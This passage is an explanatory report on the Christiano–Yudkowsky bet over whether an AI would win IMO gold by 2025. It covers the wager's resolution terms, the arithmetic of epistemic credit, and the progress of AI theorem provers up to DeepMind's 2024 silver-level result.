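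Christiano was uneasy about the odds too. He believed that most people working in deep learning without inside knowledge of current projects would go even higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. He guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, but he wasn't sure. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion, and to be nearer to 50-50 himself.

Christiano returned to the difficulty in May 2022, in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), which criticised Yudkowsky for implying a good forecasting record without making forecasts that anyone could score. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had found it quite hard to reach even this one forecast. Anyone who makes such a bet in a hurry knows that there are good objections he hasn't noticed. There is also adverse selection, because an opponent who can choose among many of his opinions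 will bet against the one most likely to be wrong.

### Readers who disputed the numbers

One reader of the February 2022 post put the chance of gold at 30%. When another asked why, he said he had only an intuition that gold would be easier than most people thought, and that what they had seen so far was "the thin edge of a wedge". Others criticized how Christiano had divided his forecast, with 8% for gold and 4% for the hardest problem.

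A commenter called toner thought that the hardest problem was the more likely of the two. The people who choose the problems care about what is hard for students and have no particular reason to consider machines. Toner's example was problem 3 of 2005, an inequality in three variables. One way to prove that an expression is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, which a computer can search for. With the right tool in Lean, the proof might take one line. The problem-setters might also choose something close to a special case of a theorem already in Lean's library.

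Christiano estimated a 2–3% chance that a given paper would have such an inequality in the hardest slot, or roughly 10% over four contests. He thought a serious effort would have about a 50% chance of solving it. Together these give 5%, more than the 4% he had allowed for all ways of solving the hardest problem combined. The 5% assumes that somebody makes a serious effort, so it doesn't quite refute the 4%, but it leaves very little of that 4% for other ways of solving the problem. He put the chance of a problem that followed from a known theorem below 1%. He kept his number and said that people could fairly mark him down if an AI succeeded by solving a problem of this kind, though he would regard it as a technicality.

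The former IMO medallist agreed with Christiano that an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, but thought Christiano had made the gap between the two probabilities too small. He considered it extremely likely that a program could already solve most IMO geometry problems once somebody had translated them into algebra, which would be worth 14 points on a paper with two of them. Based on AlphaCode, DeepMind's program for competitive coding, he put the chance that an AI could solve the easier combinatorics problems by 2024 at over 50%. That would bring the total to 21 points, and one algebra or number theory problem of medium difficulty would bring it to 28. The hardest problem allows no such shortcut. He thought the two probabilities could be close only if the wager excluded programs with special tools for particular kinds of problem, and it didn't.

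Toner and the medallist disagreed about which event was more likely, but both relied on the fact that problems that are hard for students may be easy for machines. Each gave reasons to raise one of Christiano's probabilities, but not to lower the other. Christiano told the medallist that his argument was quite plausible, and that the medallist most likely gave gold a much higher probability than Christiano did.

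Metaculus had given 8% to an AI meeting the full Grand Challenge, including its open-source rule, while Yudkowsky gave 16% to the ability alone. Some of the gap between the two figures could therefore come from the rule, though one reader suspected that most of the Metaculus forecasters had overlooked it and would have been more pessimistic if they had noticed it.

Yudkowsky's "at least" also set no upper limit on his estimate. Christiano thought Yudkowsky might want more credit for a win than 16% would earn him, and encouraged him to name a higher figure in public while there was still time. He also emailed him. Yudkowsky never gave a new number, so Christiano settled on exactly 16%.

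## What exactly would have counted as a win?

Under the terms in Christiano's February 2022 post, an AI built before that year's IMO had to be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". A silver or bronze would not count in Yudkowsky's favor unless he made a separate prediction about those medals.

Both men dropped the rule that the makers had to release the system openly. Christiano had told Yudkowsky in November that he didn't care about it because he didn't expect anyone to publish a winning model. Dropping it kept the wager about what AI could do but made a win harder to verify, since anyone can rerun a program that was public before the contest and see that its makers did not adjust it to the problems. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a separate betting market about the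 2025 contest, pointed out that without such a rule people would have to take the developer's word.

The post also didn't specify whether the proofs had to be formal. The IMO Grand Challenge required proofs written in Lean, to remove ambiguity about the marks, and at least one reader assumed that the wager did too. Christiano later said that he would accept either kind. By then nobody was running the challenge, so it was up to Christiano and Yudkowsky to settle any doubt about the rules they had borrowed from it. In a November 2024 forum thread, Buzzard told a newcomer that the challenge was "basically an inactive idea from many years ago". Daniel Selsam, who had been driving it, had lost interest after becoming convinced that informal proofs were the way forward.

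### The hardest problem

Christiano's separate 4% forecast covered the same four contests under the same conditions, but the AI had to solve the hardest problem on the paper. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing the paper, but his choice could then have depended on what the AI had already solved, so he committed to a rule. The hardest problem would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it would be problem 3.

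The two exceptions reflect Christiano's view of which problems are easy for machines. The second applied in 2024, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was a functional equation, which is algebra. DeepMind's system solved problem 6 but not problem 3, the one that counts under his rule.

When readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* criticized the rule, Christiano listed some alternatives. He could have ranked certain types of problem lower, such as inequalities with a fixed number of variables. He could have chosen by field, with combinatorics first, then number theory, algebra and geometry, though he worried that this might pick an easy combinatorics problem. Or he could have asked someone who didn't yet know the machine's results which problem looked hardest for a machine. He kept the original rule but said he might want to rework it if Yudkowsky wished to bet on this claim.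 Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it to compare with Christiano's 4%.

### Two readings of "by 2025"

Yudkowsky's forecast had a later deadline. In November 2021, after objecting to the open-source rule, he gave more than 16% to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". He suggested testing this on a collection of past Olympiad problems that the system had not trained on, if one was available. When Christiano quoted the forecast in February, he left out the suggested test.

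Christiano had also used the later date once, in his early forecast of under 4%. His final forecast used the Grand Challenge's definition, which requires the system to exist before the contest. Yudkowsky didn't correct this or offer a more precise version.

The two readings agree about a system that was ready in June 2025 and won gold in July on the strength of a general ability to solve such problems. They disagree in several other cases:

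| Outcome | Christiano: built before the contest | Yudkowsky: capability by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A system finished in October 2025 reaches gold on the 2025 paper without having seen it | No | Yes |
| A system reaches gold on the 2024 paper without having seen it, but no system does so in 2025 | No | Probably yes |
| A system does well on unseen past papers but meets an unlucky 2025 paper and misses gold | No | Yes |
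| A system wins gold on an unusually suitable 2025 paper but would fail on most past ones | Yes | Arguably no |

The last case would have favoured Yudkowsky, since a lucky medal would count against Christiano on his own terms without proving the general ability Yudkowsky had described. Nobody seems to have worried about it beforehand. Traders were concerned about a result announced in October or December, because solutions to Olympiad problems appear online almost as soon as the contest ends. One trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* imagined a company saying in December that it had filtered the 2025 problems out of its training data. Outsiders could not easily check this, and he couldn't tell how Christiano or Yudkowsky would react.

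By the end of January 2025, some traders wanted somebody to give the 2024 Olympiad problems to o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, and to settle the matter at once if it reached gold. One argued that this was fair as long as OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't seen the problems. Another replied that the result could not count because the model had not existed before the 2024 contest. Christiano sided with the second trader, saying in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and a system built before it, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

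Christiano went further a few months later, writing that letting an AI attempt any past paper at any time was "obviously not what we had in mind" and that he would have given it a much higher probability. Under that rule, a company could pick a paper that suited machines, like the one from 2015. But Yudkowsky had named past problems as his test, as long as the AI hadn't seen them, and Christiano had not objected at the time. He had said he wasn't very worried about whether the two of them could judge if a system had overfitted, or learned its answers from the test material.

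Christiano was more sympathetic to a middle version, in which companies could attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year. He thought he would have given it 10%. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, Christiano wouldn't love it, but he wouldn't think it crazy. He would conclude that they had been predicting different events. With Christiano at 10% and Yudkowsky at 16%, a win for Yudkowsky would have multiplied his relative weight by 1.6, or about two thirds of a bit of evidence.

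### The market's rule

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, had opened the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* soon after the February 2022 post. It would resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Chen explained there that if the two disagreed, he would wait for them to confer, but the market would still resolve YES. He kept the end of 2025 as the deadline unless Yudkowsky said otherwise, and added that date to the title in July 2024.

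This made the market easier to win than the wager. It was enough for either man to say that an AI had succeeded on his own reading, so Yudkowsky could have settled the market by claiming victory. One trader complained that the rule favoured YES. A concession by Christiano would be better evidence, since he had the lower forecast and would be admitting that he had lost credit. The vagueness also caused trouble for Manifold, which hastily opened a version of the market with sweepstakes prizes, then closed it because the criteria weren't good enough.

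A trader asked Yudkowsky whether he would rule on edge cases, such as when it was unclear how long a system had spent on each problem. Yudkowsky replied on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the debate had been fairly noticeable, so he expected that he and Christiano would work out how it had settled. He hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use. He didn't give any criteria, but Christiano did.

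### Christiano's conditions

Christiano posted his conditions in a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) linked to them at the start of June, more than a month before anybody outside the IMO could know the problems. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025, the day of the first exam paper, had completely solved enough problems for gold.

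"Built" meant that the software was written, the computing cluster physically existed, and somebody had already chosen the program and settings for the attempt. The developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, because they could then make small changes to suit those problems without training on them. The separate market about the 2025 contest allowed a month for results, and traders there noticed this weakness. One trader thought that a company could try many versions of a prover and that at least one version would very likely qualify by chance.

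With no public code to inspect, Christiano treated delay as a warning sign. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest and there was no clear evidence that it had adjusted the system after a failure. After a week he would become more suspicious, because a company whose system was ready had no real reason to wait.

He also ruled out picking the best of many attempts, so a company could not run a hundred systems, or the same system a hundred times for four and a half hours each, and report whichever one won gold. A system with a 1% chance of gold on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of winning at least one gold in a hundred attempts. But if the system needed only 1% of the company's computing power, the company could run a hundred copies at once as a single larger system making one attempt. It would need to have already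 set an automatic rule for choosing among the copies' answers.

Separate companies could each make an attempt, and any success would count. This left some room for a fluke, because more attempts mean more chances to get lucky, whether they come from one company or many. But the rule followed from the forecast, which was about whether any AI would succeed.

A system writing natural-language proofs could draft many candidates for each problem, but it had to choose one itself. A contestant hands in one solution, and picking the correct one from a hundred drafts takes mathematical skill. That June, Joseph Myers took the same view on the Lean forum where Rute had discussed the Grand Challenge. He also wanted a human-like limit on how much work the AI could submit.

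The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point after the contest, in comments that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints. He imagined a team leader who collects the work of six students and submits only the best solution to each problem. The leader might also give them several days, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody does well. Students who can't always reach bronze under normal conditions might then reliably reach gold. Christiano's conditions cover most of these changes. They don't stop a company from hiding a failure, but a hidden failure could not win the wager for Yudkowsky.

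The time limit was four and a half hours for each day's problems, the same as for the contestants. Christiano thought companies might report times only for single problems, so he added a rule for estimating the rest. Suppose a system solves problem 4 almost instantly and problem 5 in two hours, and its makers don't say how long it spent failing on problem 6. Christiano would assume it had divided the time evenly between problems 5 and 6, with two and a quarter hours for each, so problem 5 would count. A three-hour solution to problem 5 would count only if the system had an explicit method of dividing its time differently.

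If nobody would say how long the system had run, and its design seemed to benefit from a very large amount of computing, Christiano would assume that it had exceeded the time limit and that its makers were keeping quiet for that reason. He doubted most of his complications would ever matter, but thought this one might. DeepMind's 2024 system had needed up to three days for some of the problems it solved. At least one reader had thought this a technicality, since more machines working in parallel might have finished in time. Christiano required the cluster to exist already, so a company couldn't claim credit for hardware it might have used, but it could still use as much hardware as it had. Tao compared that to giving students an expensive machine in which months or years pass during the exam.

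Like the Grand Challenge, Christiano gave no partial credit. He expected the companies to mark their own proofs and would accept the result if it looked defensible. He reasoned that experts seldom disagree about whether a proof is fully correct, and he didn't want to argue about whether one deserved 6 points or 7. Myers was stricter and thought that the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's. Christiano's leniency could have mattered a great deal, because at a threshold of 35 an AI with five solutions cannot lose a point.

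If it was really unclear how the markers would have scored a proof, Christiano would estimate the probability that the solutions would have earned full marks on enough problems, assuming a capable team leader argued for them before the Jury, and concede that fraction of the bet. He would lean towards counting a proof as a failure if it was unlike anything a contestant could submit, for example because it was far too long.

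His last safeguard allowed people to translate the problems into Lean or any other formal language, as long as the translation didn't make a problem easier. The test was whether seeing the translation would meaningfully help a human contestant. In particular, if a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer itself.

The sixth problem of 2024 shows how translating a problem into Lean can raise doubts. It asked for the smallest whole number c such that, for every function of a certain kind, the expression f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2, and the Lean statement that DeepMind's system proved already contained the 2. Some readers concluded that people had given it the answer, but according to Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who assessed the proofs for DeepMind, the system had generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many of them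 by finding counterexamples, and worked on a short list of the rest. Christiano's test would have allowed that. The 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided the question because they worked from the ordinary wording of the problems.

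## What was at stake, and how much could one result prove?

If an AI won gold under these terms, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of epistemic credit. If no AI did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit. Both amounts come from multiplying the weight given to each forecaster by the probability he assigned to what happened.

### Working out the stake

Suppose a reader trusts Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% equally and wants to know how far the result should change that. She can picture 1,000 possible worlds, 500 in which 8% is the right probability and 500 in which 16% is. An AI wins gold in 40 of the first group and 80 of the second. When she learns that an AI has won gold, she should trust Yudkowsky's number twice as much as Christiano's, because it is right in 80 of those 120 worlds. If no AI wins gold, she should trust Christiano's number slightly more, because it is right in 460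 of the other 880 worlds and Yudkowsky's is right in 420.

The rule gives the same answer without the worlds. The factor is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 for a gold and 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.095 for no gold. Expressing these factors in bits allows the results of several bets to be added. One bit is a factor of 2, two bits are a factor of 4, and 1.095 is 0.13 bits, which Christiano rounded to an eighth.

The two prizes are so unequal because neither man expected a gold. Christiano put the chance of no gold at 92% and Yudkowsky put it at 84%, so that outcome would do little to show whose forecast was better. Christiano would have to win between seven and eight bets like this one to earn as much as Yudkowsky could from a single gold medal.

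One bit of evidence doubles how much a reader trusts one man relative to the other, so the reader's final view depends on where they started. Someone who had trusted Christiano nine times as much as Yudkowsky would still trust him four and a half times as much after an AI won gold.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano calculates his numbers by treating himself and Yudkowsky as members of a "mixture of experts", a forecast that takes a weighted average of several forecasters' predictions and adjusts the weights after each result. A commenter there pointed out that this is equivalent to each man betting his credit on a prediction market by the Kelly rule, which means staking the fraction of his wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run.

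Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that if everyone in a market bets by the Kelly rule, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each result moves money between them exactly as the rule above moves trust. If Christiano and Yudkowsky start with 1,000 points each, the market price of a gold is 12%. Christiano stakes 333 points against it and Yudkowsky stakes 45 on it. After a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 points and Christiano 667, a ratio of two to one. Without a gold, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955.

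Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that someone who starts with equal weights on two forecasters and updates them by this method will never end up more than one bit behind the better of the two on the log score, for any number of questions and any results. The log score, the usual measure of a forecast here, is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In bits, the penalty for a gold is 3.64 for Christiano and 2.64 for Yudkowsky.

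Nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their probability under this score. If Christiano had believed 8% but announced 1% to look bolder, he would have gained about 0.1 bits if no AI won gold and lost 3 bits if one did. By his own odds, he would have lost about 0.14 bits on average.

### What the revisions saved Christiano

Christiano's estimate was much lower than 8% before he looked at the old papers, and a gold would have counted far more against him at that earlier estimate. The table holds Yudkowsky's estimate at 16%.

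| Christiano's forecast | If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains | If not, Christiano gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 bits (a factor of 16) | 0.24 bits |
| 4% | 2 bits (a factor of 4) | 0.19 bits |
| 8% | 1 bit (a factor of 2) | 0.13 bits |

The 1% forecast was for 2024, a year before the final deadline, so the top row is slightly exaggerated. But going from 1% to 8% raised Christiano's penalty by only a tenth of a bit in the likely case of no gold, and lowered it by three bits in the unlikely case of a gold.

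Those three bits had nothing to do with AI. Christiano pointed out in his comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that no progress in the field had prompted his revisions, so his early numbers weren't really evidence about AI forecasting. He also thought his final number was too low because he had wanted to be consistent with what he had already said. If so, part of the bit he staked reflected his reluctance to change his mind in public.

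### What each man expected to win

Both men expected to gain, because each judged the bet by his own probability. Yudkowsky saw a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits. Christiano saw a 92% chance of gaining 0.13 bits and an 8% chance of losing one, for an average gain of about 0.04.

At these rates, whichever man was right would need, on average, 20 to 25 such bets to gain a single bit. The result turned out to be worth a whole bit, but before the event both men should have expected to learn very little from it. At Christiano's earlier figure of 4%, the expected gains would have been about 0.16 and 0.10 bits, so his research into past papers reduced them by about two thirds.

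When Christiano encouraged Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, he compared the stake with that of a bet in which one of them said one third and the other two thirds, which the rule also scores as a factor of two. That bet would have been far more useful, because either man could have won a full bit, and each would have expected to gain a third of a bit, nearly seven times what Yudkowsky could expect from the Olympiad bet.

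Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for the opposite kind of bet, on an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't. Christiano could then have won a large amount from one surprising event, as Yudkowsky could with the Olympiad. They found no clean disagreement of this kind that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days".

### One event and two percentages

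Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold at about one in six, and Christiano put it at about one in twelve. Events with either probability happen often, so one gold doesn't show which estimate was right.

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 8% likely happen about 8% of the time, or once in every twelve or thirteen forecasts. Checking his calibration takes many such forecasts, and the Olympiads of 2022 to 2025 provided only one result. An AI gold is therefore consistent with Christiano being well calibrated. It counts against him only in comparison with someone who gave it a higher probability.

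If no AI had won gold, the result would have been even weaker evidence. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% had been exactly right, there was an 84% chance that no AI would win and that Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit of evidence in his favor. The wager was therefore most likely to give Christiano slightly more credit, whichever man had the better estimate.

The comparison also leaves out other forecasters. The reader who had posted 30% beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits when the gold came, almost the margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Anyone who had said 90% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 2.5 bits. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he also thought an AI gold by 2025 was unlikely.

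### Why Christiano wanted more bets

When Christiano announced the stake, he wrote that "these kinds of updates are slow going", and he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets. He had made the same point to Yudkowsky in November 2021, using an example in which he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%. He said he would gain a factor of two if none of them happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did.

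The arithmetic is nearly right. Each event that fails to happen favors Christiano by a factor of 0.96 / 0.88 = 1.09, and eight of them multiply to 2.0, or one bit. If one event happens, it favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 3, but the seven that don't happen reduce his advantage to 1.6. Eight bets would have given Christiano a realistic chance of winning a full bit, since by his own odds there was a 72% chance that none of the events would happen.

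Eight bets at the final forecasts, 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, would be less decisive. If none of the events happened, the evidence would favor Christiano by about a factor of two. If one happened, it would favor Yudkowsky by only 6%, and if two or more did, it would clearly favor him.

It would take many more bets to tell reliably whose probabilities were better. Even if Christiano and Yudkowsky made fifty independent bets at these odds, and one man's probabilities were exactly right, the other would still finish ahead about one time in five.

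Simulations of more varied questions give similar results. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability of each event, and others who make errors of various sizes. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions, a standard significance test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, also estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from luck.

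One reader of the Metaculus simulation wondered whether a difference nobody can detect after 100 questions matters. For the Olympiad alone, it probably doesn't, since hardly anyone would have acted differently on a forecast of 8% than on one of 16%. But people were using the two men's forecasts to judge their views about takeoff, where the disagreement is large and there may never be 100 questions to settle it.

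More questions only help if they are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. One advance in language models could decide several of the bets Christiano suggested, such as those on programming, translation and chatbots. Eight bets won for the same reason provide little more evidence than one, so multiplying the factors would greatly overstate what they proved.

### Should outsiders have moved that far?

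In the first version of his announcement, Christiano said that readers who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if Christiano won.

A commenter objected that this didn't follow. He would update by a factor of something like 1.05 for a gold and 1.005 for no gold. He thought a factor of two was far too strong, especially since neither man appeared to have put much effort into the question. He would also have wanted to know more than whether an AI won. For example, a gold in 2022 should move people further than one in 2025, but the wager treated both the same.

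At a factor of 1.05, it would take fourteen golds to double Yudkowsky's weight, which a factor of 2 does with one. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that a bettor who stakes only a fraction of the Kelly amount behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor who has moved his belief towards the market price. The factor would fall from 2 to 1.05 if both men staked about 7% of the full Kelly amount. They would then be betting as if they believed the chances of a gold were 12.3% and 11.7%, and the factor for no gold would be 1.007, close to the commenter's figure. The commenter was in effect treating more than nine tenths of the difference between the forecasts as noise.

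The commenter who had brought up Kelly betting gave reasons for updating less than the rule suggests. People already have other evidence about the two men, and it isn't independent of this bet. Someone who thinks Christiano underestimates AI, for instance, has already allowed for part of the result. The bet also compared a few hours of thinking by Christiano with a few hours by Yudkowsky, but readers want to know whose model of AI is right, and neither man's forecast came from his model. Somebody who shared Christiano's view of gradual progress could easily have said 14%, and against that forecast a gold would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.14.

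The factor of two is the right score for this one question, but it is a poor guide to how much to trust either man about anything else, because both forecasts were very noisy. One had gone from 1% to 8% in a week, and the other was somebody else's number doubled.

Christiano moved the two sentences to a footnote because he accepted that they were "unreasonable as a prescription". He still endorsed the rule in general, but said readers could reasonably not update much either way because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. His promise to give Yudkowsky one bit of credit if an AI won gold stayed in the main text.

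## How close did AI come before 2025, and what did other forecasters expect?

In July 2024 an AI came within one point of the gold threshold, but it spent days on problems that contestants must solve in hours. When Christiano published the terms two and a half years earlier, the best programs could prove only the occasional easy Olympiad problem. Few forecasters expected AI to improve so quickly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, the experts gave a gold by 2025 about the same chance as Christiano did, and the superforecasters gave it much less.

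### The first provers

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes the system that prompted Christiano to publish, a language model that wrote proofs in Lean. OpenAI gave it a set of statements without proofs, ranging from easy to hard. The model proved the few it could, trained on its own proofs and tried again. After eight rounds it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems written in formal language, up from a previous best of 29.3%. Its successes included two problems adapted from the IMO. OpenAI wrote that it was "still very far from best-student performance", because the model solved challenging Olympiad problems only occasionally.

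Nine months later, Meta AI's *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (2022) reported ten solved IMO problems. Meta's prover explored many branches of a possible proof, much as a chess program explores moves. One of the ten problems was to prove that a + b is at least 19 if 7 divides none of the whole numbers a, b and a + b, but 7⁷ divides (a + b)⁷ − a⁷ − b⁷. A contestant would factor the expression as 7ab(a + b)(a² + ab + b²)², which shows that 7³, or 343, divides a² + ab + b². Since (a + b)² is larger than a² + ab + b², it is greater than 343, so a + b is at least 19. Meta's program instead ruled out every case in which a + b is 18 or less, which covers only 153 pairs of numbers. Meta AI acknowledged that this might be one of the most approachable IMO problems and that checking every case rarely works.

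The next advance was AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000 (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The average gold medallist would have solved about 26. One part of the system uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from a diagram. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the deduction starts again. The developers trained the language model on 100 million computer-generated theorems.

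AlphaGeometry solved problem 3 of the 2015 IMO, to which Christiano had given even odds. The former IMO medallist who had criticised Christiano's forecast had claimed that existing software could very probably solve most such geometry problems by algebra. Trinh and colleagues tested this claim by giving two algebraic methods up to 48 hours for each of 30 problems. One method solved ten and the other solved four.

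That spring, a reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wrote that Yudkowsky seemed on track to win. However, AlphaGeometry could solve only geometry problems, which are usually worth 7 or 14 of the 42 points.

### How AlphaProof worked

For the 2024 contest, Google DeepMind paired an improved AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, which handled the problems outside geometry. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof works. At any point in an unfinished proof, Lean can display what is already known and what remains to be proved. A neural network takes this display as input, generates possible next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program then tries the generated steps in Lean, discards any that Lean rejects and concentrates on the most promising branches. When a step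 splits the goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so the search prioritizes the one that looks hardest.

AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A prover has no opponent and needs a supply of problems instead, but people had translated very few into Lean. DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its language model, to translate more. From about a million problems in ordinary language, it produced some 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem. It got only 60% of a sample of IMO problems right at the first attempt, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean could check the result. The network trained on every proof and disproof that passed. Translation and training together used about 180,000 days of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips, spread over thousands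 of them.

For the hardest problems, a longer search was not enough, so AlphaProof kept training after it had seen the problem. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variations, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof practised on these until it could prove the original problem or ran out of time.

Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry. It solved 33% with two minutes of search on one chip and 58% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem. At the larger budget it solved 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra, but only 20% of the combinatorics.

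On the miniF2F test problems, the best published scores had risen slowly from 36.6% for OpenAI's prover to 41.0% for Meta's and 43.4% for the best system before the 2024 contest. AlphaProof scored 96.3% with the two-minute search. Hubert and colleagues corrected some faulty problems in the collection and warn that the scores aren't perfectly comparable as a result, but the corrections could hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points.

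### Four problems out of six

Google DeepMind announced the result on 25 July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, and AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6. Only five contestants solved problem 6. Neither system solved problems 3 and 5, which were combinatorics. Gowers and Myers marked the solutions by the IMO's rules and gave all four full marks, for a total of 28 points. The gold threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

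Some people thought DeepMind had been lucky, especially with problem 6. The 2024 exam had two algebra problems, two combinatorics, one number theory and one geometry. On exams with that mix, its systems should solve roughly 3.4 problems on average, judging by AlphaProof's success rate in each field and the 83% of past geometry problems that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve. Solving four was therefore a good result, but not a very unlikely one.

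DeepMind also gave the 2024 problems to an experimental system that worked in ordinary language and needed no translation into Lean. The company didn't publish a score, and said only that the results "showed great promise".

### Would it have counted?

DeepMind's system would have failed the wager's terms even with one more point, mainly because it took too long. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version, but AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three solutions, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Under that time limit, DeepMind would have had one solution and 7 points, which earns a student an honourable mention.

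More chips would have shortened the work. The largest budget in the benchmark tests was 500 chip-days per problem, which about 2,700 chips could complete in four and a half hours if they shared the work perfectly. They couldn't, because each round of training builds on the one before. DeepMind might have got much closer to the time limit with enough hardware, but it didn't demonstrate this, and the wager was about a system that existed.

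The missing point was also harder to gain than it looks, because without partial credit a machine had to solve a fifth problem completely. However, four solutions would have been enough for gold in four of the ten years Christiano had reviewed, and in one of those years the time limit would have been the only serious objection to awarding it.

Christiano's terms allowed the translation into Lean. DeepMind's experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand after consulting the judges, who cared more about whether the system could solve the problems than whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator successfully translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. Problem 5 was much harder to state in Lean, and the experts' attempts on the first day failed.

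Hubert and colleagues also settle the dispute over whether people gave AlphaProof the answers, and they did not. For each problem that asked for an answer, Gemini wrote 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one.

Problem 1, for example, asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where the brackets mean rounding down. Testing α = 1 and n = 2 rules out the guess "all whole numbers", because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer, the even whole numbers, passes every such test.

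AlphaProof's quick check disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. Gowers had noted that many of the guesses were equivalent, which would have left fewer distinct alternatives than the percentage suggests. Either way, the system found the answers itself, as Christiano's terms required.

Christiano later ruled out adjusting a system after seeing the problems, and AlphaProof's training during the contest could also look like a violation. But DeepMind had stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the IMO released the problems. The later training was an automatic part of the program, so AlphaProof probably would have met this condition.

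The result would not have met Christiano's separate 4% forecast either, because his hardest-problem rule pointed to problem 3 that year.

A year later, in his comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that the kinds of problem solved in 2024 matched well with what he had expected machines to solve. He was more surprised by the speed, and put public progress in mathematics over the four years near the 90th percentile of his expectations. That is roughly what an 8% forecast implies when the event comes close to happening.

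### The prediction sites

In November 2021, the median Metaculus forecast was that an AI would meet the Grand Challenge in 2039. By early 2025, the median of 284 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had moved to April 2026, with half of the probability between February 2025 and March 2028.

Just before the 2025 contest, the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 21 June 2026, according to the related questions on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The contest takes place in July, so a literal reading gives about even odds of success at the 2025 contest or earlier. However, many forecasters probably just spread their probability smoothly over dates, without accounting for when the contest is held. Forecasters gave only a 17% chance that the XTX prize, which is for an openly shared AI that reaches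 gold standard, would be won in 2025.

Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* asked about language models that anyone could use. In December 2024, when it had only 15 forecasters, its median was November 2025. By July 2025, the median had moved to January 2026. All three questions required some form of public access, which the wager didn't, so people who expected a private system to come first would have given the wager better odds than these questions.

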